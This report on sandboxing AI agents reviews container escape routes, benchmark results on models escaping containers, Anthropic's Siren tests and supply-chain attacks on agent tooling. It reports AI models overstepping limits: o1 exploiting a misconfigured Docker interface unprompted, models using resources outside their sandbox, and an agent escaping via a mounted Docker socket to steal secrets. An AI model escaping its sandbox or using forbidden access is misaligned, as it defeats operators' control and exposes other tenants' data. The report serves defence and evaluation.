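Updates do not help if the configuration gives the container power over the host. Docker's `--privileged` option is the most direct way to do this. It grants every Linux capability and access to the host's devices, and disables the default seccomp filter and AppArmor profile. The container keeps its own namespaces, but root inside it can mount the host's disk. Wiz ended its demonstration of CVE-2024-0132 by starting a privileged container, which could change any file on the host, monitor network traffic and debug running processes.

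Developers use privileged mode to run Docker inside a container during automated builds, to test storage or network software, and to access unusual hardware. They also use it to quickly get past "permission denied" errors without working out which capability is missing.

The Docker socket, a special file that programs use to send requests to the Docker daemon, gives similar power less visibly. Developers mount it into a container so that a build job, a monitoring tool or an agent can start other containers, which is often easier than running a second copy of Docker. But any program that can use the socket can request a privileged container. Mounting the socket read-only does not prevent this, because programs can still send requests through it. The misconfigured Docker interface that OpenAI's o1 model found in 2024 gave the model the same kind of access.

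Host mounts vary more in how dangerous they are. Developers mount a project folder so that an agent's edits appear in their own editor at once, and they may mount a package cache to save time. If they mount their whole home directory, the agent can usually read their SSH keys and cloud credentials without escaping the container. A root process with write access to the host's system directories can change programs that the host later runs. Sarai mentions a developer tool at the software company SUSE that mounted the host's entire `/dev` directory to set up terminals, although a much narrower mount would have worked.

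On Kubernetes, the permissions attached to a pod matter as much as its mounts. A pod usually receives a token that lets its programs send requests to the control plane. If the pod's account can create pods, code inside can request a privileged one that mounts the host's files, unless the cluster has a rule against such pods. If the account can read stored secrets, the code can collect other services' passwords without leaving its container. Developers grant broad permissions because agents that deploy or repair services need some of them, and finding the smallest sufficient set takes time.

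Cluster permissions can also extend the damage from an ordinary escape. CNCF warns that an attacker who reaches the host may gain access to the kubelet, the program that manages containers on each Kubernetes machine. The attacker would then control every other pod on that machine and possibly the whole cluster.

### Files that other programs run later

An agent with none of this access may still affect the host through the files it is supposed to write. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a study for the security company Pillar, examines four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. These tools run on a developer's computer and have sandboxes meant to protect everything outside the project folder.

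The researchers describe seven ways around the sandboxes. In four of them, the agent wrote a file in the project folder, and a program outside the sandbox later ran it or followed its instructions. Developers' tools routinely do this. An editor extension finds and starts the project's Python interpreter, a Git integration reads the repository's settings, and a task runner launches the commands in a configuration file. These features rest on the assumption that a person wrote or reviewed the files.

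The other three had different causes. One sandbox allowed every operation its designers had not thought to forbid. Another tool approved a command because its name sounded harmless, without checking its arguments. In the third case, agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach the Docker socket.

Three vendors have released patches, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, while Google downgraded the two reports about Antigravity. Google considered those attacks hard to carry out because an attacker would first have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository with hidden instructions. This is a fair point about outside attackers, but an agent looking for a way out on its own does not need that step. Pillar sells a product that tracks such files, so it benefits if customers see the problem as widespread,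 but the vendors' patches support most of the individual findings.

A stronger sandbox would not have stopped the four attacks that relied on files, because the developer's tools read the files in the project folder whether a container or a virtual machine wrote them. If the agent works on a separate copy of the project, someone can check its changes, including those to configuration files, before any program on the host acts on them. The copy alone does not solve the problem, because the developer eventually wants the results back.

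## How well can AI agents break out of containers?

SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues built for their experiments, measures how often a model notices and exploits a weakness when the model's only aim is to get out. In each of its 18 tasks, the researchers planted a known weakness. Four of the weaknesses are in Kubernetes or its permissions, eight are in the container runtime or its configuration, and six involve the kernel. They include a mounted Docker socket, a privileged container, Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and the runc flaws of 2019 and 2024.

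Each container runs inside a virtual machine, its host, so an agent that breaks out ends up there and still cannot reach the researchers' own systems. To succeed, the agent has to submit the contents of one text file on the host. The prompt tells the agent to escape but not which weakness to look for. The agent has an internet connection but no search tool. Each model gets five tries at each task. In the first round, each try could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

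A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional who knows container escapes would need to complete them. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and the three ratings for each task were within two levels of each other.

### Results from the first nine models

The first results, from March 2026, covered nine models. OpenAI's GPT-5 escaped most often, in 50% of its runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 49%. Both succeeded in every run on the six easiest tasks and in about 40% of runs at level 3. No model solved a task at level 4 or 5. Many runs cost about $1.

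Smaller models did much worse overall, but most could exploit the simplest misconfigurations. When the Docker socket was mounted, eight of the nine models escaped every time, and the ninth, GPT-5-nano, escaped in three of five tries. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that such misconfigurations easily arise in developer tools and quickly built agent prototypes.

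The researchers made some mistakes of this kind themselves. During development, models found four unplanned ways out. Two relied on default login credentials in the software that managed the virtual machines, and one of these used a private key that the software's maker publishes and the model had memorized. The other two used a kernel flaw other than the one under test, because the old kernels contained several.

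Five tries per task leave a wide margin of error. A model that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, at the 95% confidence level that Marchand and colleagues use. GPT-5's ten failures at level 4 are compatible with a rate of up to 28%. These failures were weak evidence that the models could not do the tasks.

The researchers also ran the tasks with a hint that named the weakness. With budgets below 100,000 tokens, hints helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal. With larger budgets, Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, while GPT-5 gained little. An attacker who plants instructions for an agent to read can include such a hint, so a model's unaided score may understate the danger from prompt injection.

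### Newer models and larger budgets

In a later revision, Marchand and colleagues added newer models and allowed them 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original limit. The strongest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved every task at least once and escaped in 84% of its runs. The table shows the share of runs in which each model escaped. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had the original token limit, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had the higher one.

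| Difficulty | Tasks | Expert's estimated time | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10–30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1–2 hours | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | | 49% | 52% | 64% | 84% |

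GPT-5's total is 49% here because the revised count includes one more failed run. The revised paper gives Opus 4.5's success rate as 49% in one place and 56% in another. The 49% is the share of runs in which it escaped (44 of 90), and the 56% matches the share of tasks it solved at least once (10 of 18). The 52% in the table fits 44 successes in 84 runs, which excludes some runs interrupted by errors. The revised results also include two Opus 4.5 successes on a level 5 task, although the text still gives its success rate at that level as zero.

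Marchand and colleagues compare the 56% with Mythos Preview's 100%. Both figures count tasks solved at least once, but some of the gain may come from Mythos Preview's larger budget of 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 is a fairer comparison because it had the same budget. It escaped in 66% of its runs, so Mythos Preview was clearly better. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5.

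In the first round, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. This pattern is an average over many tasks. On one task, successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that an escape takes some minimum amount of work and that very short attempts would fail. On another, successful runs took widely varying amounts of work, so several short attempts might do as well as one long one.

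Retries matter because an attacker needs only one success. On the task where Mythos Preview did worst, it escaped in one of five runs. If that is its true rate and the tries are independent, it has an 89% chance of escaping at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A service that starts a new container for every job lets an attacker try again with each job.

With the larger budget, success on easy tasks rose to 100%, but success on harder tasks leveled off, largely because of crashes. Agents sometimes broke their own sandbox while trying an exploit and could run no more commands, so their remaining tokens were useless. This happened in 47% of GPT-5.5's failed runs, 65% of Opus 4.6's and all 14 of Mythos Preview's. The typical crash came about 11% of the way through a run. The leveling off therefore does not show that the models had reached the limit of their ability. Crashes also help explain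 why Mythos Preview did worse at level 4 than at level 5, since half of its failures were on the two level 4 tasks.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. This makes sense for measuring escapes, but crashes can also do harm. In 18 of 75 crashed runs, the whole virtual machine stopped responding. On a shared host, such a crash would interrupt every other tenant's work.

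### From the benchmark to real systems

Because the researchers planted every weakness, the scores measure how often an agent escapes from a container with a known weakness. They do not help an operator estimate how likely a particular container is to have one. Nobody was monitoring for attacks, so the agents did not have to avoid detection. The researchers excluded escapes from virtual machines, leaks through shared hardware and attempts to persuade a person to help.

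The agents had no web search or long-term memory, which may also have lowered their scores. Marchand and colleagues expect that better-equipped agents might do better. No task required an agent to discover a new flaw, but agents have since done so in OpenAI's kernel run and in Dinaburg's virtual machine test (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, 2026).

The security company Sysdig has observed an AI agent escape from a container in a real attack. The agent got in through a flaw in marimo, a program for interactive Python notebooks, and found the Docker socket mounted in the container. It tested whether Copy Fail would give it more rights, started privileged containers to reach the host, and read the host's password file and SSH keys. It also used a stolen Kubernetes token to copy all of the cluster's stored secrets. Sysdig sells tools for detecting such attacks, which gives it a reason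 to publicize them, but the agent escaped through the mounted Docker socket, a mistake that nearly every model in the benchmark could exploit.

### Would an agent try to escape?

SandboxEscapeBench tests whether a model can escape, so its prompt gives the model a reason to. Some models still held back. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its runs, about half the rate of the older GPT-5. It stopped before using up its tokens in 92% of its failed runs, and about 46% of all its runs contained a message worded like a refusal. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Reluctance is at least as plausible, and would mean that the score understates GPT-5.2's ability.

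Agents have also crossed boundaries without being told to. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured Docker interface and used it. Models have changed greatly since then, and one episode cannot show how often this happens.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated search for sandbox escapes in transcripts of recent internal evaluations. Where the company had used its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden resources. It did find models exploiting misconfigurations, but none of these cases compromised a system outside the sandbox.

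*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) directly measures how inclined Anthropic's models are to escape by giving them routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the test, Siren, has 26 such sandboxes, including Docker and gVisor containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. A resource that would help with the task, such as a file, a password or a simulated internet service, lies outside the sandbox. The prompt may stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but it doesn't tell the model to leave the sandbox or permit it to use outside resources. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

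Anthropic classes a model's behavior as misaligned if the model uses what it finds outside the sandbox without good reason to think this is allowed, but not if it only reaches outside. Mythos 5 showed misaligned behavior in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, the rate fell to between 0.6% and 1.6%. Anthropic has not fully established why, but thinks training models to respect boundaries may have helped.

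The newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, finds the results fairly reassuring because the models rarely misused what they found. But operators use a sandbox to keep the agent inside it, and an agent that looks around outside may already have read another tenant's data.

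Some models received a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions) that described the sandbox and its rules and told them to stop and report when they lacked permission. 杨 reports that this made them reach outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting sandbox flaws and an automatic check on each action before it ran. With all three measures, the misaligned rate fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

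Anthropic cautions that these rates are not estimates of how often such behavior occurs in real use. The scenarios are unusually tempting, which probably raises the rates. But a model that recognizes a test may behave better. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also examine this possibility.

The improvement in newer models is less complete in some other settings. Anthropic simulated a real security incident in which Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions substantially less often, but still at what the company calls "concerning rates". Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

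A well-behaved model protects best against an agent that oversteps while trying to finish its job. It protects less well if injected instructions mislead the agent, and not at all if a customer uploads code written by another model. A service that runs code for strangers therefore has to plan for what the most capable available models can do, however well its own model behaves in tests like Siren.

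## How much protection do hardening and gVisor add?

An operator who expects capable or hostile code can make a container much stricter than Docker's defaults. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives an example that removes every Linux capability, runs the agent as an ordinary user, makes the root file system read-only, cuts off the network, and limits the container to 2 gigabytes of memory and 100 processes. Anthropic still calls the strength of container isolation "setup dependent". For untrusted content, it considers gVisor, a user-space kernel from Google, often worth the overhead.

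### What each setting stops

| Setting | What it stops | What it leaves | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping Linux capabilities | Flaws in kernel code that requires a capability | Flaws that any process can reach | Package installers, `ping`, network tools |
| No new privileges | Becoming root through programs such as `su` | Kernel flaws that need no such program | `sudo` |
| User namespaces and rootless mode | Use of root's identity on the host after an escape | Most kernel flaws | Some package updates, shared folders |
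| Stricter seccomp filter | Flaws behind the blocked system calls | Flaws behind the allowed calls | Debuggers, older or unusual programs |
| Landlock | Access to files outside a list | Kernel flaws reachable without those files | Programs that use unexpected paths |
| Read-only file system | Lasting changes to the container's own programs | Changes in memory and in writable folders | Package installation, builds, caches |
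| Resource limits | Exhaustion of memory, processor time or process slots | Every kind of escape | Large builds, parallel tests |

Landlock, added to Linux in 2021, lets a program without root privileges limit which files it and its child processes can use. An agent program can apply it before running each command to stop the command from accessing the agent's credentials.

Read-only settings protect less than they appear to. Anthropic's example forbids running programs from the writable temporary folders. This stops an agent from running a program it has compiled there, but Python can still read and run a script from the same folder. In November 2026, Docker also fixed a flaw, CVE-2026-135124, that let a process in a container make a read-only host folder writable while someone was copying files into the container. Copying the files could then change the host's folder.

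Dropping capabilities and filtering system calls have a better record. The security bulletins for Google Cloud's Kubernetes service, GKE, allow a rough test. Six bulletins published between April 28 and May 14, 2026, described Linux flaws that could give an attacker more rights on the host. GKE's Autopilot mode applies a default seccomp filter and withholds `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, the right to configure networks. In its default configuration, Autopilot was safe from the flaws in five of the six bulletins, though in some cases this was because its host system lacked the faulty code. Standard clusters, where users have to turn on the filter themselves, were exposed to several of the same flaws. The flaw in the sixth bulletin, Copy Fail, affected both.

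### The dispute over user namespaces

A user namespace translates user IDs, so root in a container can be an ordinary user on the host. Rootless mode also runs the container engine as an ordinary user. If a malicious image causes the runtime to write to the wrong file, the runtime then has only that user's permissions. User namespaces blocked the 2019 runc attack for this reason.

However, user namespaces also expose more of the kernel. As with CVE-2022-0185, a process that creates one can reach kernel code, especially networking code, that used to be open only to administrators and that developers may never have written with hostile users in mind. One of the two ways to exploit Dirty Frag also requires the attacker to create a new namespace to obtain `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, according to Google Cloud.

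Much of the disagreement disappears once the two uses of namespaces are separated. The runtime adds protection by setting up a namespace before the untrusted code starts, but letting that code create more namespaces is dangerous. Docker's default filter blocks the code from creating them and still allows the runtime to set one up.

Rootless mode makes it harder to restrict user namespaces, because the engine has to create one as an ordinary user, and a host that permits this may permit it for other programs too. Forbidding it everywhere would break other sandboxes. Web browsers use user namespaces to confine web pages, and Anthropic's lightweight sandbox for Linux depends on bubblewrap, a tool that also uses them. On a machine used only to run sandboxes, where all untrusted code runs behind a seccomp filter, user namespaces probably do more good than harm. The case for allowing them is weaker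 on a shared server where strangers can log in directly.

The compatibility problems are mostly small but numerous. A container can use only the user IDs the host has assigned to it. Ahmer M. (2026) describes package updates on Rocky Linux that fail because they try to assign files to a user ID outside that set. Ubuntu lists `ping` among the commands that may fail. According to Kinvolk's *Tips and tricks for user namespaces with Kubernetes and containerd* (2023), Kubernetes cannot combine user namespaces with direct access to the host's network or process list, which some monitoring tools need.

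Early support in containerd, the program that manages containers on many Kubernetes machines, also used extra storage because it copied the whole image for each new pod to change the owner of every file. A service that starts a fresh sandbox for each job would have needed 200 gigabytes of copies for 100 sandboxes from a 2-gigabyte image. Containerd documentation hosted by Google describes a kernel option to copy only the files' ownership records, and later versions of containerd avoid the copying.

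### Copy Fail as a test

Most of the settings in the table did nothing against Copy Fail. The exploit needed no capability, so dropping capabilities did not help. A read-only file system did not help either, because the exploit changed the cached copies of files that were already read-only. Forbidding new privileges would have stopped the first public demonstration, which relied on `su`, but it would not have stopped an attacker from changing a Python file that another tenant's container later loaded.

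A seccomp filter could help, since the exploit had to open an AF_ALG socket to reach the kernel's cryptography code. Docker's default filter allowed these sockets until version 29.4.2, which changed the filter to block them. But programs can also create sockets through `socketcall`, an older system call that handles many network operations, mainly for 32-bit programs. It keeps the socket type in the program's memory, which a seccomp filter cannot read. Docker therefore blocked `socketcall` altogether, expecting that few programs still used it.

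Blocking `socketcall` broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including some written in Go and the game-server tool SteamCMD. In version 29.4.3, Docker allowed `socketcall` again and added rules to its AppArmor and SELinux policies. AppArmor and SELinux check a socket when the kernel creates it, so the rules apply whichever call a program used. Docker kept the seccomp rule as a second layer.

The fix depends on the host running AppArmor or SELinux. Without either, a container can still reach the cryptography interface through the older call, which 64-bit programs can also make. According to Docker's release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github moby/moby docker-v29.4.3*, the SELinux rule works only if the operator has turned on an option that is off by default. An operator who installed the update on a Red Hat or Fedora system without turning on that option could easily have believed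 that the gap was closed.

Docker has since started blocking unneeded parts of the kernel before anyone reports a flaw in them. In September 2026, it closed the same `socketcall` gap for sockets that communicate with a virtual machine's host, and in November its default profiles began to block obsolete socket types.

Removing the code from the kernel would be more reliable than filtering. A message on an Openwall security mailing list (2026) reports that AF_ALG's maintainer has marked the interface as deprecated. General-purpose Linux distributions still can't disable it, partly because the wireless-network program iwd needs it. The sender has also proposed removing the feature that passes file pages to the cryptography code without copying them.

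Rootless mode gave partial protection. dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) ran the public exploit in rootless Podman, which the GNOME desktop project uses for its build machines. The exploit produced a root shell in the container, but on the host this root was an ordinary user who could not read the password file or interfere with other users' processes. The article concludes that gaining root in the container did not matter outside the namespace.

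That conclusion is too strong, because the test examined only what the new root shell could do. Containers still share the page cache. Im found that other namespaces do not divide it, and user namespaces do not either. Rootless Podman stores each user's images separately, which limits sharing between users. But if a build service runs every job under one account, the jobs can share image layers, and one job could alter a program that another job runs.

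Removing the program used in the demonstration also prompted optimism, but it closed only the easiest route and left the flaw exploitable. Sidero Labs' *Exploit Fail* argues that Copy Fail "barely touches" the company's Talos Linux, a minimal system for Kubernetes hosts, because Talos has no `su` or other program that gives its user root's rights. Sidero Labs acknowledges that privileged containers were at risk and tells customers to update. However, according to the Talos security advisory, reproduced in Miggo's *GHSA-m38g-vww2-mvgx*, anyone able to start a pod on a worker machine could take over that machine completely.

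### Hardening the kernel itself

All the settings so far limit what a process can request from the kernel. Linux also has defenses meant to make kernel flaws harder to exploit once a process has reached them. *SoK*, a paper by Hu, Ding and colleagues for the February 2026 security conference NDSS, compared 51 of these defenses with 121 public exploits for 102 kernel flaws.

Hu and colleagues divided each exploit into three phases. First, an error such as a miscounted reference corrupts some of the kernel's memory. Then the attacker turns this corruption into a more useful ability, such as writing to a chosen address. Finally, the attacker uses that ability to gain root privileges or read secrets. The researchers found 64 recurring techniques across the three phases, including 23 that none of the 51 defenses stopped. They judged 31 of the defenses obsolete or possible to bypass.

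Defenses that depend on secrecy did particularly badly. Linux loads the kernel at a random address to hide the location of its code from attackers. All 33 exploits that chained together fragments of existing kernel code could get around this, since an attacker who leaks one address can work out the others. Only 4 of 70 relevant exploits could bypass defenses that check whether the kernel is about to jump to a legitimate destination. Hu and colleagues recommend prioritizing isolation and permission checks over randomization.

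Distributions also differ in which hardening features they enable. In June 2025, the number enabled ranged from 17 in a version of MX Linux for new hardware to 38 in Arch Linux's hardened edition. Ubuntu had 28 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had 33. The MX version turned off random placement of the kernel in memory, and openSUSE turned off checks on data copied between the kernel and programs. These counts are only a rough guide, because a weak defense counts as much as a strong one.

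The study covers memory corruption, which accounts for about 70% of recorded kernel flaws, according to the study. Copy Fail corrupted no kernel data structures and needed no secret address, so many of these defenses could not detect it. They make the flaws they do address harder to exploit but don't provide a boundary, as OpenAI's 948 root exploits demonstrated.

### How gVisor handles a system call

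gVisor places a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C, the main language of Linux. When the script from the earlier example opens `/work/results.csv`, the request takes a different route:

1. **Interception.** In gVisor's usual mode, Systrap, a seccomp filter catches the script's system call. The host kernel does not carry out the request. It interrupts the script with a signal, and gVisor's handler passes the request to the Sentry through shared memory. Another mode, KVM, uses the processor's support for virtual machines to switch to the Sentry directly. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on physical machines and Systrap inside virtual ones.
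2. **Answer.** The Sentry keeps its own lists of processes, open files and mounted file systems, and has its own network code. It looks up the path and checks permissions against these records. It can answer many requests alone, such as a request for the script's process ID.
3. **File access.** In the original design, the Sentry could not open host files. It asked a separate process, the Gofer, which opened the file and returned a handle. To save time, current versions normally let the Sentry open files itself, starting only from folders for which the Gofer has given it handles. The Sentry still cannot see the rest of the host's file system, and its own filter forbids it to follow symbolic links.
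4. **Reading and writing.** The Sentry uses the handle to read or write the file, which does require the host kernel.

The Sentry also depends on the host for memory, threads, timers and moving network packets. *gVisor and Kata Containers*, an unofficial explainer, says the Sentry can make about 50 host calls in the design with a separate Gofer, compared with more than 250 for a process in a default Docker container. The script cannot make these calls directly, so an attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then find a second flaw in the part of the host kernel that the Sentry can use.

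gVisor's Sentry has no AF_ALG interface, so Copy Fail could not start. The flaws in the other five bulletins from spring 2026 did not affect Google Cloud's gVisor service either. In the Copy Fail bulletin, Google advises customers to use gVisor instead of relying on containers as a security boundary, because container escapes are "very common".

### What gVisor costs

Early measurements gave gVisor a reputation for being slow. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, large downloads 2.8 times as long, and opening a file through the Gofer 216 times as long. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) also found lower network throughput in gVisor than in ordinary containers.

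Anjali and colleagues also traced which host kernel code ran. gVisor caused the host to run more kernel code than ordinary Linux programs did, even though the Sentry handled most requests itself. This weakens the claim that gVisor keeps programs away from the host kernel. But the amount of code that runs is an imperfect measure of danger, because under gVisor the Sentry determines which requests reach the host, and an attacker has much less control over their details.

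gVisor's speed depends heavily on how it intercepts system calls. *Running gVisor in production at scale in Ant* (2021) measured one very simple system call at 62 nanoseconds on ordinary Linux, 830 with gVisor's KVM mode and 6,249 with ptrace, an older mode built on a debugging feature. For a program that makes 100,000 such calls per second, KVM would add about 0.08 seconds to each second of work, and ptrace about 0.62. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) introduced a faster replacement for ptrace that also works well inside virtual machines.

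Many published figures predate that change. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, Junior (2026) asked why new tests did not match the official ones, and a gVisor developer replied that the official guide was about six years old and needed a refresh. Anthropic estimates almost no slowdown for pure calculation, a slowdown of about 2 times for simple system calls, and 10 to 200 times for programs that constantly open and close files. The last two estimates are close to the 2019 results, so they may overstate the slowdown in current versions. Installing packages and compiling large projects involve many small files, so an operator should time those tasks before deciding.

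There is now better evidence about gVisor's compatibility than about its speed. In an April 2026 post on the gVisor blog, engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent report that they run millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. They ran 74,379 programming tasks in both gVisor and ordinary containers. At first, 85.18% succeeded in gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. After repairs, 86.91% succeeded in gVisor.

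The totals were nearly equal, but in a set of 89 command-line tasks, two that worked in ordinary containers still failed under gVisor. One bug made the terminal program tmux use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Other failures came from missing system calls or from tests that depended on exact timing. gVisor also conflicts with some other protections. Mirantis, which sells a container engine, notes that operators have to turn SELinux off for gVisor containers.

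### gVisor's own flaws

gVisor has had security flaws of its own. In 2018, its filter on host calls mistakenly allowed one that can rename files on the host (CVE-2018-16359), and a counting error in its shared-memory code let a program overwrite the memory of root's processes inside the sandbox (CVE-2018-19333). In CVE-2025-2713, gVisor's runtime briefly kept root-like rights while starting, which let ordinary users read restricted files. The developers fixed all three. This record is far shorter than Linux's, but gVisor is also a smaller program that fewer people have tried to break. OpenAI's large search covered Linux, and a similar search of the Sentry would be stronger evidence than the short list of past flaws.

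The programs that prepare a gVisor sandbox remain a weak point, as the 2024 NVIDIA toolkit flaw showed. In June 2026, Google Cloud announced several flaws in containerd. In CVE-2026-53488, containerd copied labels from an image's settings without checking them, and could then run an attacker's command on the host. Another flaw, CVE-2026-53492, let an attacker add host folders and devices to a container that containerd was restoring from a saved state. In both cases, containerd acted on the malicious settings before it started gVisor, so the Sentry could not block them. Attackers needed permission to create pods, and Google Cloud advised customers to give that permission only to trusted users until patches arrived. An agent that only sends commands to a sandbox it did not create does not need that permission.

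## What do packages and images bring into the sandbox?

An agent that needs to draw a chart may install a plotting package, which brings in its own dependencies. This code normally runs with the same rights as the agent's own scripts, so it can read the same source code, use the same access tokens and send data over the same network connection. A hostile package can therefore steal code or tokens without escaping the container, and it would have the same access inside gVisor or a virtual machine.

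In March 2026, attackers published two infected versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to many AI models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for SSH keys, database passwords, environment variables, and credentials for cloud services and Kubernetes. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In one version, the malware ran even if no program used the library. The software developer Simon Willison explains that this version included a `.pth` file, which Python processes whenever it starts.

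Isolation can still limit the damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that the malware could also spread through Kubernetes clusters and install lasting backdoors. In a sandbox without a Kubernetes token, such malware has few ways to spread through the cluster, and deleting the sandbox after the job removes any backdoor inside it. But stolen credentials keep working until they expire or someone revokes them.

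Hostile code can arrive in the base image, in a package the agent installs during a run, or in the software that builds and starts the sandbox.

### Base images and the xz backdoor

Operators usually build their sandbox image on top of a public one, called the base image. Any hostile code in the base image is present in every sandbox from the start.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most Linux distributions. A developer using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for two years, gained its maintainers' trust and then added a backdoor. The backdoor was in a library that some distributions load into their SSH server, the program that accepts remote logins. It let the holder of a secret key into the machine. When the public learned of it at the end of March 2024, Debian, Fedora and openSUSE had already distributed infected packages.

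*Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security company Binarly, reports that 12 infected Debian images were still on Docker Hub, the main public image library, in August 2025. Other publishers had built images on top of them, bringing the total to more than 35. Four of these derived images were the newest their publishers offered. The true total is probably higher, because Binarly looked only at Debian and checked only a small part of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories. Docker provides no index of the images built on a given base.

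Binarly asked Debian to remove its 12 images, but Debian kept them online as "historical artifacts", according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. The danger to a typical agent sandbox is small, because an attacker would need the secret key and network access to a running SSH server. But the images could have contained malware that acts without waiting for a connection, and they stayed available for more than a year after the backdoor became widely known. A malicious image can also exploit the flaws in runc and the NVIDIA toolkit described earlier.

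### Packages and the Shai-Hulud worm

In September 2025, a self-replicating program called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The program searched each machine for GitHub tokens and cloud keys and sent them to the attacker, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The program also used stolen npm credentials to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages, which then infected other people's machines.

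A new version infected almost 500 packages that November, according to *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), an alert from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC. LiteLLM told its users that a related attack in May 2026 reached more than 170 npm packages and two Python packages. One of the Python packages was the official library of the AI company Mistral.

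A sandbox that holds a token for publishing packages can help such a worm spread. Even without a token, an agent that installs the newest version of every package for each job is an easy target. Many people's systems install packages this way. *Incident Report* (2026), from PyPI, the main Python package registry, says that the infected LiteLLM versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes in March. People and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times. Based on the library's usual download rate, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs at the time fetched whatever version was newest.

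Other figures are lower. LiteLLM says the infected versions were available for about 40 minutes, and Willison cites 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably more reliable because it runs the registry and removed the packages itself. There must be fewer victims than downloads, since mirrors and security scanners also download packages.

### Build tools and model gateways

The software that builds and starts sandboxes usually runs outside them and has more privileges than the agent. The attack on LiteLLM in March began with one such tool, Trivy, which many developers use to check images for known flaws.

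On March 19, attackers redirected version labels in the component that runs Trivy on GitHub to a malicious release, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains. LiteLLM's build system always fetched the newest Trivy without checking it against a known fingerprint, according to Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. The LiteLLM team believes this gave the attackers the credentials they used five days later to upload the infected versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

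LiteLLM tightened its release process afterwards, but attackers published another infected version on October 21. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to a configuration file that the company had accidentally made public in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM removed the file but did not revoke the key.

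*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that the attacker used the key to get into that tool and eventually stole three GitHub tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker used stolen tokens to submit the malicious release and to approve it. Requiring a second developer to approve each release gives little protection if an attacker can act as both developers.

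The infected version was on PyPI for about two hours. Martin reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models those credentials could access.

LiteLLM often runs as a gateway between an organization's agents and its model providers, so it holds the keys for all of those providers. A sandbox around the agent's code does not protect these keys if the gateway itself is malicious. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malware also requested the credentials of the machine it was on from the cloud provider's metadata service. A sandbox with no stored passwords could therefore still leak cloud credentials if it can reach that service.

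### Invented package names

Language models sometimes invent plausible package names. An attacker who registers such a name can wait for an agent to install the package, a trick known as slopsquatting. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails.

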